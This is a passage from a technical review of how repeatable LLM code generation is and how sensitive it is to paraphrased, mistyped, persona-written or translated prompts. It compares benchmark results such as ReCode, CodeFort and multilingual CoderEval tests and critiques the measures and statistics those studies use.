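Haiku 4.5 returned the same program 50 times in the simplest experiment, but with these prompts it returned between 6 and 21 different programs. Jacopin attributes the change to the prompts, which is plausible, though Anthropic may also have changed how it served the model between the experiments. Identical output on every run of one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is repeatable in general.

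RNJ-1 ran on a local machine, and its second version came from the first request after the model loaded. That response had 2,341 tokens and kept all 73 tests, while the other 49 responses had about 870 tokens each and kept 34 tests. Someone who started the model and ran the prompt once would have seen only the atypical version.

A count of distinct programs is a poor measure of how often two runs match. If 50 runs produce six distinct programs, one program might appear 45 times and the other five once each, so that 81% of pairs match. If the six appear about equally often, only 15% match. Within-prompt agreement would distinguish these cases, but the table doesn't give the frequencies needed to calculate it.

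### How far the heap task can be trusted

The finding that variation doesn't affect correctness is based mostly on an easy task for the models, implementing a heap. Jacopin chose the heap because it needs at least six methods and some care with edge cases, and argues that simpler tasks would have been uninformative. But the heap is a textbook data structure, and all nine models in the simplest experiment produced a working version every time, so the pass rate there can't reveal any effect of variation on correctness.

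The small number of runs is another limitation. If ten independent runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 50 passes, that upper bound falls to about 6%. In the experiments on test placement, Jacopin counted how many of the supplied tests each program kept, not how many it passed, so the claim that those differences are cosmetic is also less well supported.

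Mistral Medium is a counterexample from the same study. In 50 runs of the Rust prompt with 28 tests, all at the same temperature, it returned 50 different programs, and only 31 of them compiled. Those 31 passed every test the suite was set to run. A developer who sent the prompt once therefore had a 38% chance of getting code that didn't compile. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that would surface in Python only when the program runs, if at all, so variation that is harmless in one language may not be in another.

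Jacopin also attributes one of Mistral Medium's differences to run-to-run variation, but the prompt is a more likely cause. The model kept all 28 tests in all 50 runs, but in a single run with a different set of 22 tests, it kept none. If it dropped the tests at random, it would probably have done so at least once in the 50 runs.

In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025), Donato, Mariani and colleagues used much more varied tasks. They asked GPT-4o, another model from before 2025, to write 548 Java methods from open-source projects, ten times each at temperatures of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2. They recorded whether each method compiled and passed the project's tests, but not whether the ten versions were the same. The pass rate was 36.4% at temperature zero and 37.7% at temperature 2.

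Their data still contain indirect evidence about repeatability. For each method, Donato and colleagues calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. If $c$ of the $n = 10$ runs passed, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A method that passed in three of ten runs has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@5 of 0.92. A method that passed in all ten runs, or in none, has the same value for every $k$. The more the average rises with $k$, the more often verdicts differ between runs. Extra attempts added few newly solved methods at temperature zero, so most verdicts must have repeated, but they added more at the higher temperatures. Donato and colleagues still warn that temperature zero doesn't fully prevent variation, and recommend two or three runs even there.

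A model can get the same result on every run by failing every time. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a method that checks whether the rows of a matrix differ in length. At temperature zero, it failed all ten times and kept making the same few mistakes, such as leaving out brackets. At temperatures of 1.2 and 2, it sometimes succeeded.

A top-p of zero should leave only the highest-scoring token, so it should have much the same effect as temperature zero. Yet with top-p at zero and a temperature of 1.2, Donato and colleagues found that 49.3% of responses passed and that five attempts were enough to solve most of the methods. Repeated attempts shouldn't help greedy decoding that much. They note that some systems don't support a top-p of exactly zero, so the service may have handled the setting differently. Their results are for the settings they requested, which may differ from those the service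 applied.

### Security flaws and coding agents at default temperature

Models sample tokens at random at default temperature, so studies using that setting can't measure how repeatable a model is at temperature zero. They do show which results stay stable even when the programs vary from run to run.

For *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) generated C++ programs for 851 competition problems with Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Each model attempted each problem three times at a temperature of 1. Runtime checks for memory and arithmetic errors flagged 8.6% to 9.8% of the programs that compiled, depending on the model. Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three attempts. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the rate is a property of the models and not a result of random sampling.

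The rate of flawed programs can stay the same across runs even if different tasks produce them each time. Suppose a model writes programs for 1,000 tasks twice, and 90 are flawed in each round. The same 90 tasks could be flawed both times, but if flaws occurred independently at random, only about eight would be. A company can estimate its overall risk from the rate alone, but a developer who wants to know whether regenerating one program will bring back the same flaw needs to know how many tasks were flawed in both rounds.

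Coding agents have further ways to vary, because they read files, run tests and choose their next step from the results. A different choice early on changes the model's later input. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 coding tasks, using hidden tests to decide success. In an additional experiment, Sonnet 5 ran three times on each combination of five tasks and five setups, at its default temperature, the only one it accepts. All 75 runs succeeded.

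Weinberger and Hozez were studying cost, and as with the heap, a perfect success rate can't show whether the agent made the same edits each time. Code size varied in the earlier study of Claude agents, which suggests that the edits may have differed here.

### Which results can be compared

The table leaves out the GPT-3.5 replication because of its contradictory figures.

| Study | Model | Task | Requested temperature | Runs per prompt | Measure | Result |
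|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | CodeContests | 1 | 5 | Tasks with no test on which all outputs match | 75.76% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | CodeContests | 0 | 5 | Same | 43.64% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4 | CodeContests | 0 | 5 | Same | 41.21% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 0 | 5 | Same | 18.29% |
| Jacopin | Claude Opus 4.6 | Heap in Rust | 0 | 10 | Distinct programs | 6 |
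| Jacopin | Mistral Medium | Heap in Rust | 0 | 50 | Distinct programs | 50 |
| Jacopin | Mistral Medium | Heap in Rust | 0 | 50 | Programs that compile and pass | 31 |
| Jacopin | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heap in Python, tests in separate file | 0 | 50 | Distinct programs | 21 |
| Jacopin | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heap in Python, tests in separate file | 0 | 50 | Distinct programs | 9 |
| Donato and colleagues | GPT-4o | 548 Java methods | 0 | 10 | Responses that pass | 36.4% |
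| Mahmud and colleagues | Three open-weight models | 851 C++ problems | 1 | 3 | Spread in rate of runtime errors | At most 1.8 points |
| Weinberger and Hozez | Claude Sonnet 5 | Five agent tasks | Default | 3 per setup | Runs that succeed | 75 of 75 |

The three CodeContests rows can be compared directly. The HumanEval row is less comparable because its problems are easier and have far fewer tests each. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had the same prompt and number of runs, so their counts can be compared, but only for that prompt. The counts for Opus 4.6 and Mistral Medium can't be compared this way because the number of runs differs, and more runs give more chances for a new program to appear. We can tell that Mistral Medium is clearly less repeatable only because it never returned the same program twice.

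The last three rows measure success or flaws instead of sameness, so they can't be ranked against the others or against one another. The table also doesn't show whether models have become more repeatable since GPT-3.5. That would require testing old and new models on the same tasks, with the same measure and number of runs, and no two rows from different studies share all three.

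## Rewording one task description

A paraphrase robustness test rewords a task description without changing the task, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose the original prompt is for a function that returns every word of at least four characters in a string, and a tester runs the generated programs on "the quick fox runs home".

| Wording | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Original: "every word of at least four characters" | `quick`, `runs`, `home` |
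| Valid paraphrase: "all the words that have four or more characters" | `quick`, `runs`, `home` |
| Changed task: "every word longer than four characters" | `quick` |

The last wording looks like a paraphrase but describes a different program. A tester who overlooked this would count a correct response to the new wording as a lack of robustness. Inputs with only three-letter and six-letter words wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both tasks have the same answer for those inputs.

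Researchers alter descriptions in several ways, from mistyping single letters to rewriting whole sentences, and any of them can change the task by accident.

### Typing errors and synonyms

Software can imitate typing errors by replacing random characters with neighbouring keys or swapping adjacent letters. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for code models, turns "at least" into "ar leasy" by replacing characters. A reader can still understand the phrase, but an error in a number or a piece of code can change the task. For example, 4 is next to 5 on most keyboards, so one slip can turn "at least 4 characters" into "at least 5 characters". *ReCode* protects code in the description by parsing the prompt together with a correct solution, collecting the names of functions, variables and types, and leaving those names unchanged.

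Software that substitutes synonyms usually finds them in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and often picks a meaning that makes no sense in programming. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, "string" becomes "chain". *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a request for the largest number that "divides n evenly, smaller than n" turning into "separate n evenly, modest than n". A model could still work out that task from the function name and example result in the prompt (5 for the input 15). Other bad synonyms are harder to spot. "Unique" can often replace "distinct", but the unique items of `[3, 1, 3]` could be `[3, 1]` or just `[1]`, the only item that appears once.

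Wang and colleagues asked five people who knew Python to rate each of 150 pairs of original and altered prompts, which included changes to code as well as to descriptions. For 90% of the pairs, most raters said the change preserved the meaning exactly. The raters found the altered prompts less natural than the originals, mainly because of the typing errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, naturalness fell from 0.92 to 0.80 for MBPP and 0.75 for HumanEval.

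### Paraphrases by software and by people

Automatic paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) paraphrased descriptions of 892 Java methods in two ways. They used PEGASUS, a language model trained to paraphrase, and back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language, in this case French, and back. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each new sentence meant the same as the original, and a third settled their disagreements.

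| Method | Same meaning | Different meaning | No new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 666 (74.7%) | 225 (25.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Back-translation | 688 (77.1%) | 104 (11.7%) | 100 (11.2%) |

A tester who used PEGASUS without checking its output would therefore give the code model a different task about one time in four. Back-translation preserved the meaning of 87% of the sentences it changed, probably in part because it changes far fewer words than PEGASUS. Changing fewer words also makes it a milder test.

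A small change in word order can make a sentence ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give the back-translated example "all words in a string at least 4 characters long", which could mean that the string has to be that long. In another of their examples, the task in both the original and the back-translation is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. InCoder-6B, an early code model, wrote `len(set(data)) == len(data)` for the original but used `!=` instead of `==` for the back-translation, so the second function gave the opposite answer.

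Larger language models can also write paraphrases. Paleyes and colleagues used Gemini and compared each paraphrase with the original using BERT score, which ranged from 0.95 to 1.0. BERT score is a weak check of meaning here, for the same reason that it is a poor way to compare programs. Replacing "at least" with "more than" in a long description changes only two words, so the score would probably stay high even though the correct program is different.

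People can depart furthest from the original wording. In the study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, four of the researchers divided up the Java methods and wrote one paraphrase of each description. Half of these paraphrases differed from the original in more than 70% of their words. The writers could also see each method's code, so they may have added details that the description left out, which would make the task easier.

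### How often Copilot's code changed

Mastropaolo and colleagues then gave the descriptions to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's Codex model at the time. Copilot had to fill in the body of each method inside its original file, and only the description changed between requests. The results are now out of date, but the study is one of the few large tests of paraphrases written by people.

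The human paraphrases led to different code for 408 of the 892 methods (46%). Where the code differed, turning one version into the other typically meant changing about 30% of its tokens. Mastropaolo and colleagues sent each wording only once in each setting and do not report a temperature, so some of the 46% may be run-to-run variation.

Copilot's code passed the project's tests for 112 methods with the original descriptions and 122 with the paraphrases. It passed with both for 98 methods, with only the original for 14, and with only the paraphrase for 24. So Copilot's success depended on the wording for 38 of the 136 methods (28%) that it solved with at least one wording, although the totals differed by only ten. The abstract gives this as "±28%", which is easy to misread as a change in the overall pass rate.

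### A worst-case pass rate

ReCode contains more than 30 transformations. Ten of them alter the description, and the rest alter function names or the syntax and layout of code already in the prompt. Its main metric, robust pass, gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds with every altered version. For each task $x$, the tester creates $s$ altered prompts and generates $n$ programs from each. Let $q_x$ be the number of rounds, out of $n$, in which the programs for all $s$ prompts are correct. With $N$ tasks in total,

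$$\text{robust pass}@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(1 - \binom{n - q_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$ This is the pass@k formula from the previous section with a stricter definition of success. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so $n$ and $k$ are both 1, and the score is simply the share of tasks that the model solves with every altered prompt.

The tested models were CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, all of which are now outdated. The largest, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval tasks with the original descriptions. It solved only 12.8% under every change to the description, a relative drop of 58%. On MBPP, the rate fell from 40.7% to 16.3%.

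The drop is so large partly because the standard is strict. Wang and colleagues applied each of the ten transformations five times, so to pass a task, a model had to succeed with all 50 altered descriptions of it. If it had an independent 98% chance of solving each one, it would solve all 50 only 36% of the time. Some of the alterations may also have changed the task, since raters found that about one altered prompt in ten did not fully keep the original meaning. A worst-case score is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary rewording breaks a program, and scores based on different numbers of variants aren't comparable.

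Alterations also helped in some cases. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 tasks with the original wording and 21 with every variant. ReCode also counts tasks whose result went from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and there were 58 of these. The model must therefore have solved at least one variant of many tasks that it failed with the original wording.

Robust pass measures correctness and not sameness, so a model that wrote a different correct program for every wording would get a perfect score.

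Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, adapted 28 of the transformations to Java, C++ and JavaScript and added stricter tests. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses robust pass to evaluate a system that translates C programs into Rust.

### Alterations that programmers consider realistic

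Random alterations may include many that people never make. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, drew up 25 categories of alteration from 43 papers and their own experience, then asked programmers which ones could occur in practice. They received 57 responses and kept the 52 from people who had used language models to write code. A majority considered 18 of the categories realistic. Because 86.5% of the respondents thought that several kinds could occur in one prompt, Chen and colleagues also tested the three combinations that respondents named most often. They did not ask how often each kind occurs, so the list doesn't show which ones matter most.

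One of their examples is an accidentally repeated word. The task was to count the distinct characters in a string, ignoring capitalization. When "does it consist of" became "does it it consist of", the model StarCoder stopped converting the text to lower case. Its new program returned 6 for `xyzXYZ`, although the prompt included this example with the correct answer, 3.

Chen and colleagues checked the altered prompts by hand and found that 86.6% of those for HumanEval and 91.8% of those for MBPP looked natural. They then tested six open-source code models, all from before 2025. Performance fell by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case. The average drops are far smaller than those in ReCode, as one would expect, because Chen and colleagues did not require a model to succeed with every variant at once.

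### Four models at temperature zero

None of these studies measures how similar the programs remain as the wording moves further from the original. Paleyes and colleagues did this for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old, at temperature zero. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Send the original prompt five times and keep the five programs as a reference set.
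2. Alter a fixed share of the prompt, called the rate $r$, and generate five more programs.
3. Compare every new program with every reference program, which makes 25 pairs, and average the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as $r$ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

They compare programs with TSED, the syntax-tree similarity described earlier. If $c_i$ are the reference programs, $c'_j$ the new ones and $n = 5$, the average similarity at rate $r$ is

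$$\bar{S}_r = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{TSED}(c_i, c'_j)$$

At $r = 0$ the prompt is unaltered, so any score below 1 is due to run-to-run variation. The effect of an alteration is the drop in score from its value at $r = 0$.

Paleyes and colleagues used three sets of tasks:

- 20 older problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises
- 20 LeetCode problems published in March 2025, after the models' training data ended
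- 22 open-ended tasks that they wrote themselves, including simulations, data science, applications and games

One study altered the prompts with typing errors, synonyms from WordNet, and paraphrases written by Gemini. It sorted the paraphrases into three levels by how much wording they shared with the original prompt. A fixed instruction to write code surrounded every prompt and did not change.

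| Alteration | Tasks | Average similarity (TSED) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three sets | About 0.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, less stable for the other two |
| Typing errors | All three sets | Falls quickly up to a rate of 60%, then stays near 0.3 |
| Synonyms | All three sets | Drops sharply at 10%, then slowly, ending just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and never below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
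| Paraphrases | All three sets | Drops clearly at the mildest level, then slowly |
| None | Their own tasks | About 0.7 |
| Typing errors or synonyms | Their own tasks | Below 0.5 after 10% of the prompt changes |
| Typing errors or synonyms | New LeetCode problems | Below 0.5 only after 50% of the prompt changes |

The paper does not specify whether the last two figures are for typing errors or synonyms. This matters because the rate is a share of characters for typing errors but a share of words for synonyms. If one character in ten is wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, whereas a 10% synonym rate replaces one word in ten. So typing errors look more harmful than synonyms partly because the same rate affects more words. At high rates, typing errors also make the prompt unreadable, and hardly anyone would send such a prompt.

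For synonyms and paraphrases, most of the loss in similarity came with the first small change. This may be because even a mild edit can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally probable, and once the program has diverged, further edits can reduce the similarity less.

On the open-ended tasks, the unaltered prompts already scored only about 0.7, so the alteration accounts only for the further fall to below 0.5.

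Paleyes and colleagues did not test correctness, so the drop in similarity could come largely from harmless rewrites, or many of the programs could be broken. Each point on the overall curves for typing errors and synonyms averages roughly 3,400 comparisons, but these come from only 62 tasks and many of the comparisons share a program, so the effective sample is smaller than that number suggests.

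### Why familiar tasks can make a model look robust

The models were least sensitive to rewording on the older LeetCode problems. Paleyes and colleagues attribute this to contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in the models' training data. A model trained on many copies of a problem and its solution may need only a few cues to recognise it. For example, even a badly mistyped request for two numbers in an array that add up to a target is still recognisable as Two Sum, one of LeetCode's best-known exercises. The model can then write the usual solution without relying on the rest of the description.

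The best evidence for this comes from comparing the old and new LeetCode problems, because both sets have the same format. Similarity fell further on the new ones, although they might also have been harder. Besides being newer, the open-ended tasks have no single correct answer and probably need longer programs, both of which would lower similarity even if no model had seen any of the tasks.

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so newer models have probably trained on them. Mastropaolo and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot had probably trained on some of the projects in their study. A model may therefore be more sensitive to wording on a company's own tasks than on these benchmarks. HumanEval prompts also include a function name and worked examples, which the model may rely on when a test changes only the description.

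Recognizing a familiar exercise can also lead a model to the wrong program. If someone asks for a slight variation, the model may overlook the difference and give the standard solution. This model would still score as highly robust on a paraphrase test. Including a few tasks with deliberately changed requirements, such as "longer than four characters" in the opening example, would show whether the program changes when it should.

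### Results published in 2026

*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to prompt changes, reports that performance on HumanEval collapsed almost completely after changes to individual words in the prompts. The models copied the altered words into their code, which then would not run. Formatting changes did less damage, and the size and direction of the effects varied between models.

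This result and the mild effect of synonyms in the experiment by Paleyes and colleagues can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a function takes an argument called `items`, and a typo in the description leads the model to write `itmes` in the body. TSED would hardly change, because the program has almost the same syntax tree as a working one, but the pass rate would drop to zero because the program crashes.

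Paul and colleagues tested older models (Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B), although their paper appeared in November 2026. They searched for the smallest change to a description that made the generated program wrong. The models were less robust on tasks with more complex solutions and on advanced topics such as multi-threading and data structures.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on predicting what programs would output, using altered versions of the CruxEval benchmark. Some alterations changed the program's input, and others rewrote the program without changing its meaning. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse on the altered versions. Because the task involves reading code, this result suggests, but does not show, that the model would also be sensitive to wording when it writes code.

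Pass rates alone also can't show how a reworded prompt leads to a failure. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* lists three possibilities: the model's reasoning may go wrong at the start, become uncertain at one step, or drift away from a correct solution. Each might need a different fix.

### Training on altered prompts

CodeFort, the work by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model on both original and altered versions of the same code. If the model simply learned to predict the altered text, it might start to write typing errors itself, so the training ignores its predictions of unnatural tokens. A further term in the training loss penalises the model when an alteration changes its next-token probabilities:

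$$L_{ALP} = \sum_{i} D_{KL}\left( p(\cdot \mid \text{altered text before } i) \;\|\; p(\cdot \mid \text{original text before } i) \right)$$

The sum covers the tokens $i$ that are the same in both versions, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the term reached zero, greedy decoding would pick the same token with either version of the prompt at each of these steps.

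Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of CodeGen, the model family that Wang and colleagues had used, with ten altered prompts per transformation. They generated five programs per problem, which suggests random sampling rather than greedy decoding. Averaged over all sizes and kinds of alteration, the worst-case pass rate rose from 14.79% with ordinary fine-tuning to 21.74%. Most of the gain came from changes to code syntax, where the rate rose by 17.94 percentage points, compared with only 3.29 points for changes to the description.

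The results for the largest model, CodeGen-6B, show how much of the improvement came from additional training of any kind.

| Version of CodeGen-6B | Pass rate, original descriptions | Worst-case pass rate, altered descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 35.96% | 12.83% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 40.07% | 20.21% |
| After CodeFort training | 37.91% | 23.13% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 7.4 of the 10.3 points gained on altered descriptions. CodeFort added the other 2.9 points but lowered the pass rate on the original descriptions by 2.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

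### Rewriting prompts into a standard form

Another approach tries to give the model the same prompt however the user words the request, without changing the model. *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Sarker, Downing and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical formulas in prompts. Algebra can prove that two formulas are equivalent, which avoids the problem of checking whether the rewording kept the meaning. For example, $x = a^b$ and $x + b = a^b + b$ describe the same relation, but GPT-4o wrote programs that behaved differently for the two versions.

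For each prompt, they generated many equivalent formulas and measured the share that led to a correct program:

$$\text{syntactic robustness degree} = \frac{|F_{eq}|}{|F|}$$

Here $F$ is the set of equivalent formulas, and $F_{eq}$ is the subset whose generated programs match a correct reference program on 100 random inputs. Without the reference, a model that always wrote a program printing 0 would count as perfectly robust. They sent each prompt five times with the most deterministic settings they could find.

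GPT-4o, a model from before 2025, averaged 83.87%. Robustness fell as the formulas differed more from the original, and depended heavily on the kind of task. The average across models was 83.80% when a program only had to evaluate the formula and 42.86% when the model first had to manipulate it, for example by integrating it.

The remedy simplifies each formula before the model sees it. One rule moves every term to the same side of the equation, and others cancel redundant terms:

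$$x + b = a^b + b \;\;\rightarrow\;\; x + b - a^b - b = 0 \;\;\rightarrow\;\; x - a^b = 0$$

Across eight combinations of models and prompting methods, this raised average robustness from 54.05% to 74.42%. The gain may be smaller for formulas that people write, because many of the test formulas came from adding and subtracting the same term or multiplying and dividing by the same number, and the simplification rules undo those changes.

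Extending this to whole descriptions would be difficult, because ordinary language has no rules for proving that two sentences are equivalent. Another language model could rewrite every request in a standard style, but it could change the task, as PEGASUS did in about a quarter of its paraphrases.

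## When different people describe the same task

Typing errors, synonyms and automatic paraphrases all change the wording of one author's description and are meant to keep its content. People who describe a task from scratch use their own vocabulary and language, break the problem into parts in their own way, and leave out whatever they take for granted.

Suppose three people want daily average temperatures from a weather station that takes a reading every hour and stores −999 when a reading fails.

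| Person | Description |
|---|---|
| Beginner | "I have a file of temperatures from a weather station. Can you make something that tells me the average for each day?" |
| Meteorologist | "Compute daily mean temperature from hourly readings. −999 means missing. Leave out days with fewer than 18 valid hours." |
| Software engineer | "Write a Python function `daily_means(readings)` that takes (timestamp, value) pairs and returns a dictionary from date to mean value." |

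On one day, the station records 10 °C in 20 of the hours and fails in the other four, which it logs as −999. A program that follows the meteorologist's description returns 10, while one that follows the engineer's description exactly averages all 24 numbers and returns −158.2. The beginner might get either result, or instructions for a spreadsheet instead of a program. The engineer's description is the most precise about the code, but it doesn't mention that −999 marks a failed reading, and paraphrasing it wouldn't add that fact.

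### Prompts that learners wrote

*How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (2023) sorts 1,666 prompts that beginners sent while working through Python exercises. Learners copied 864 of them from the task description, in whole or in part, and wrote the other 802 themselves. The main groups among those 802 were:

| Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate rewording with all the details and similar vocabulary | 335 |
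| Fewer details, or a vague version of the task | 223 |
| Unrelated to the task or to Python | 71 |
| Based on a misunderstanding of the task | 41 |

Paraphrase tests represent only the first group, which is 42% of the prompts that learners wrote themselves. Prompts in the second group often led to code that omitted details or did something unintended. The learners also had a written description to work from. Someone who starts from an idea has no text to copy, so descriptions in ordinary use probably vary more.

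Some learners sent the task description one sentence at a time. *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which students either copied the whole task, split it into subtasks, or solved some parts themselves and asked for help with the rest. When a task is split, the model writes its first code before it receives the later subtasks. If the first prompt in the weather example covers only reading the temperatures into a list, the code may discard the dates, which are needed for the next prompt.

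Real prompts can also be very short. In a student software project covered by *An Empirical Study on Usage and Perceptions of LLMs* (2024), 61 prompts averaged 18 words, excluding code. That is about the length of the engineer's description above, but the standard deviation was 17.6 words, so the amount of detail must have varied widely.

*StudentEval* (2023) contains 1,749 student-written descriptions of 48 programming problems, at least 14 per problem. Models of the time solved these problems easily from expert descriptions but often failed with the students' descriptions. Even the successful prompts led models to generate several programs that behaved differently. A student whose prompt works once may therefore have been lucky, and *From Prompts to Propositions* notes that such variation can mislead students about how good their prompts are.

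All these writers were students, so their prompts are weak evidence about how an accountant or an experienced engineer would describe a task.

### Simulated people

Paleyes and colleagues approached the question of background with personas, which are invented people with a specified education and job. They wrote four, using LinkedIn profiles and job descriptions as a guide:

- a junior software engineer who had studied computer science and worked as an intern
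- a principal software engineer who had spent much longer in industry
- an English teacher who had never programmed but used Word and Excel
- an astrophysicist who wrote Python for research

All four personas were men, so that gender bias in the model would not affect the comparison. A language model adopted each persona and reworded three deliberately vague requests: to make a calculator, a database for an online bike shop, and accounting reports. It could add any details the persona would consider relevant. For each persona and task, Paleyes and colleagues generated five prompts, picked one at random, and entered it into the ChatGPT and Claude chat interfaces.

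In their prompts, the principal engineer emphasised large datasets and cloud deployment, and the junior engineer described inputs and implementation. The astrophysicist specified data or a programming language. The English teacher asked questions such as "can you help me with that?" and described what a user would see and do.

The programs differed too. For the calculator, ChatGPT gave the junior engineer a couple of Python classes with some tests, and the principal engineer a web application. Claude gave the English teacher a plain series of loops and conditions. For the bike shop database, both engineers got a password field for users, but the teacher and the astrophysicist did not. When the teacher asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", ChatGPT returned instructions for sending it the reports to process, and no code.

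These results are suggestive, but the experiment can't show that background caused the differences. It covered 12 prompts, apparently with one response from each chat service, and chat interfaces don't let users set the temperature to zero, so the missing password field could be run-to-run variation. Paleyes and colleagues also judged the programs by inspection rather than scoring them.

The personas changed the requirements as well as the wording. Someone who asks for cloud deployment should get a different program from someone who doesn't. A language model generated the prompts, so its version of an English teacher may be closer to a stereotype than to any real teacher. A real one might describe the reports precisely after years of filling them in by hand. Paleyes and colleagues call the results illustrative and recommend repeating the experiment with human participants.

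### Prompts in five languages

Differences in language are easier to study because a translation can keep the requirements fixed. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo et al., 2026) used 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark based on open-source projects. GPT-4 translated the English descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and native speakers among the researchers corrected every translation. For example, GPT-4 had translated the "key" of a Python dictionary into Spanish as "clave", where a programmer would keep the English word.

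They sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. The 460 tasks, each in five languages, produced 69,000 programs in total. The table gives the percentage that passed the tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from English.

| Code and model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
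| Python, GPT-4o mini | 23.35 | 30.00* | 22.35 | 24.09 | 23.91 |
| Python, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.87 | 30.00* | 25.96* | 24.13* | 25.30* |
| Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.13 | 31.04* | 25.26 | 24.48 | 25.17 |
| Java, GPT-4o mini | 32.78 | 31.20* | 33.61 | 32.26 | 33.39 |
| Java, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.35 | 26.83 | 25.70 | 26.83 | 28.43* |
| Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.13 | 32.30* | 17.91* | 35.00* | 37.26 |

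Prompts in another language often did better than English ones. Chinese prompts gave the highest pass rate in Python for all three models, but this advantage disappeared in Java and did not appear consistently on ClassEval, a benchmark in which models write whole Python classes. The largest effect by far was for Claude in Java, where Hindi prompts succeeded less than half as often as English ones.

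The smaller asterisked differences are less reliable. The statistical test apparently treats each of the ten runs as a separate observation, but runs of the same prompt at temperature zero tend to be similar. DeepSeek's gap between English and Hindi in Python is 0.91 points, or about 21 of 2,300 programs. Two tasks that changed from pass to fail in all ten runs would account for nearly all of that gap.

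Some programs differed in what they did as well as in whether they passed. One task was to list all the subclasses of a Python class. The program from the Chinese prompt collected them in a set, which removes duplicates, and passed. The program from the English prompt used a list, which could contain the same subclass twice, and failed. In another task, validating a stored object, the program from the English prompt checked that certain directories existed, while the one from the Chinese prompt checked the contents of a file.

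Every prompt kept the function's name and arguments in English, because the tests needed them, and the models almost always used English names in the code. When Afrin and colleagues translated the names into Italian for 100 Python tasks, 88% of GPT-4o mini's programs used only Italian names, while 58% of Claude's programs mixed Italian and English. Even when the names were in English, the language of the comments was inconsistent. Comparing exact text would therefore show differences between languages even if the code did the same thing.

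Afrin and colleagues write that language models have broken the language barrier to learning programming. The result for Hindi and Java is hard to reconcile with that claim. A beginner who speaks no English also might not supply an English function signature.

The ten runs could have shown how repeatable each model was in each language, but the paper does not report how many programs were identical. It reports that measures such as code length and number of warnings did not differ significantly between the first run, the second run and so on. Even a very unrepeatable model would probably produce this result. If every program were randomly either 10 or 20 lines long, each run would still average about 15 lines. The test could detect a steady drift from the first run to the tenth, but not random variation between runs.

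### Searching for the nearest wording that changes behaviour

In *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measure how far a description can change before the program behaves differently. Their method, scenario domain analysis, uses $\Delta(t, M)$, introduced earlier as the distance from a description $t$ to the nearest failing variant $x$. It considers only variants within one scenario, a type of use such as writing database queries. A variant fails if its program and the program for $t$ give different outputs on at least one test input.

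To estimate this distance, the software generates many paraphrases, sorts them from nearest to farthest, and requests a program for each in turn. It stops at the first one whose program behaves differently. The method records the distance of that first failure, $FF(t)$, and of the last success before it, $LS(t)$, and averages each over the set of tasks $T$:

$$R^{o} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \|t, FF(t)\|, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \|t, LS(t)\|$$

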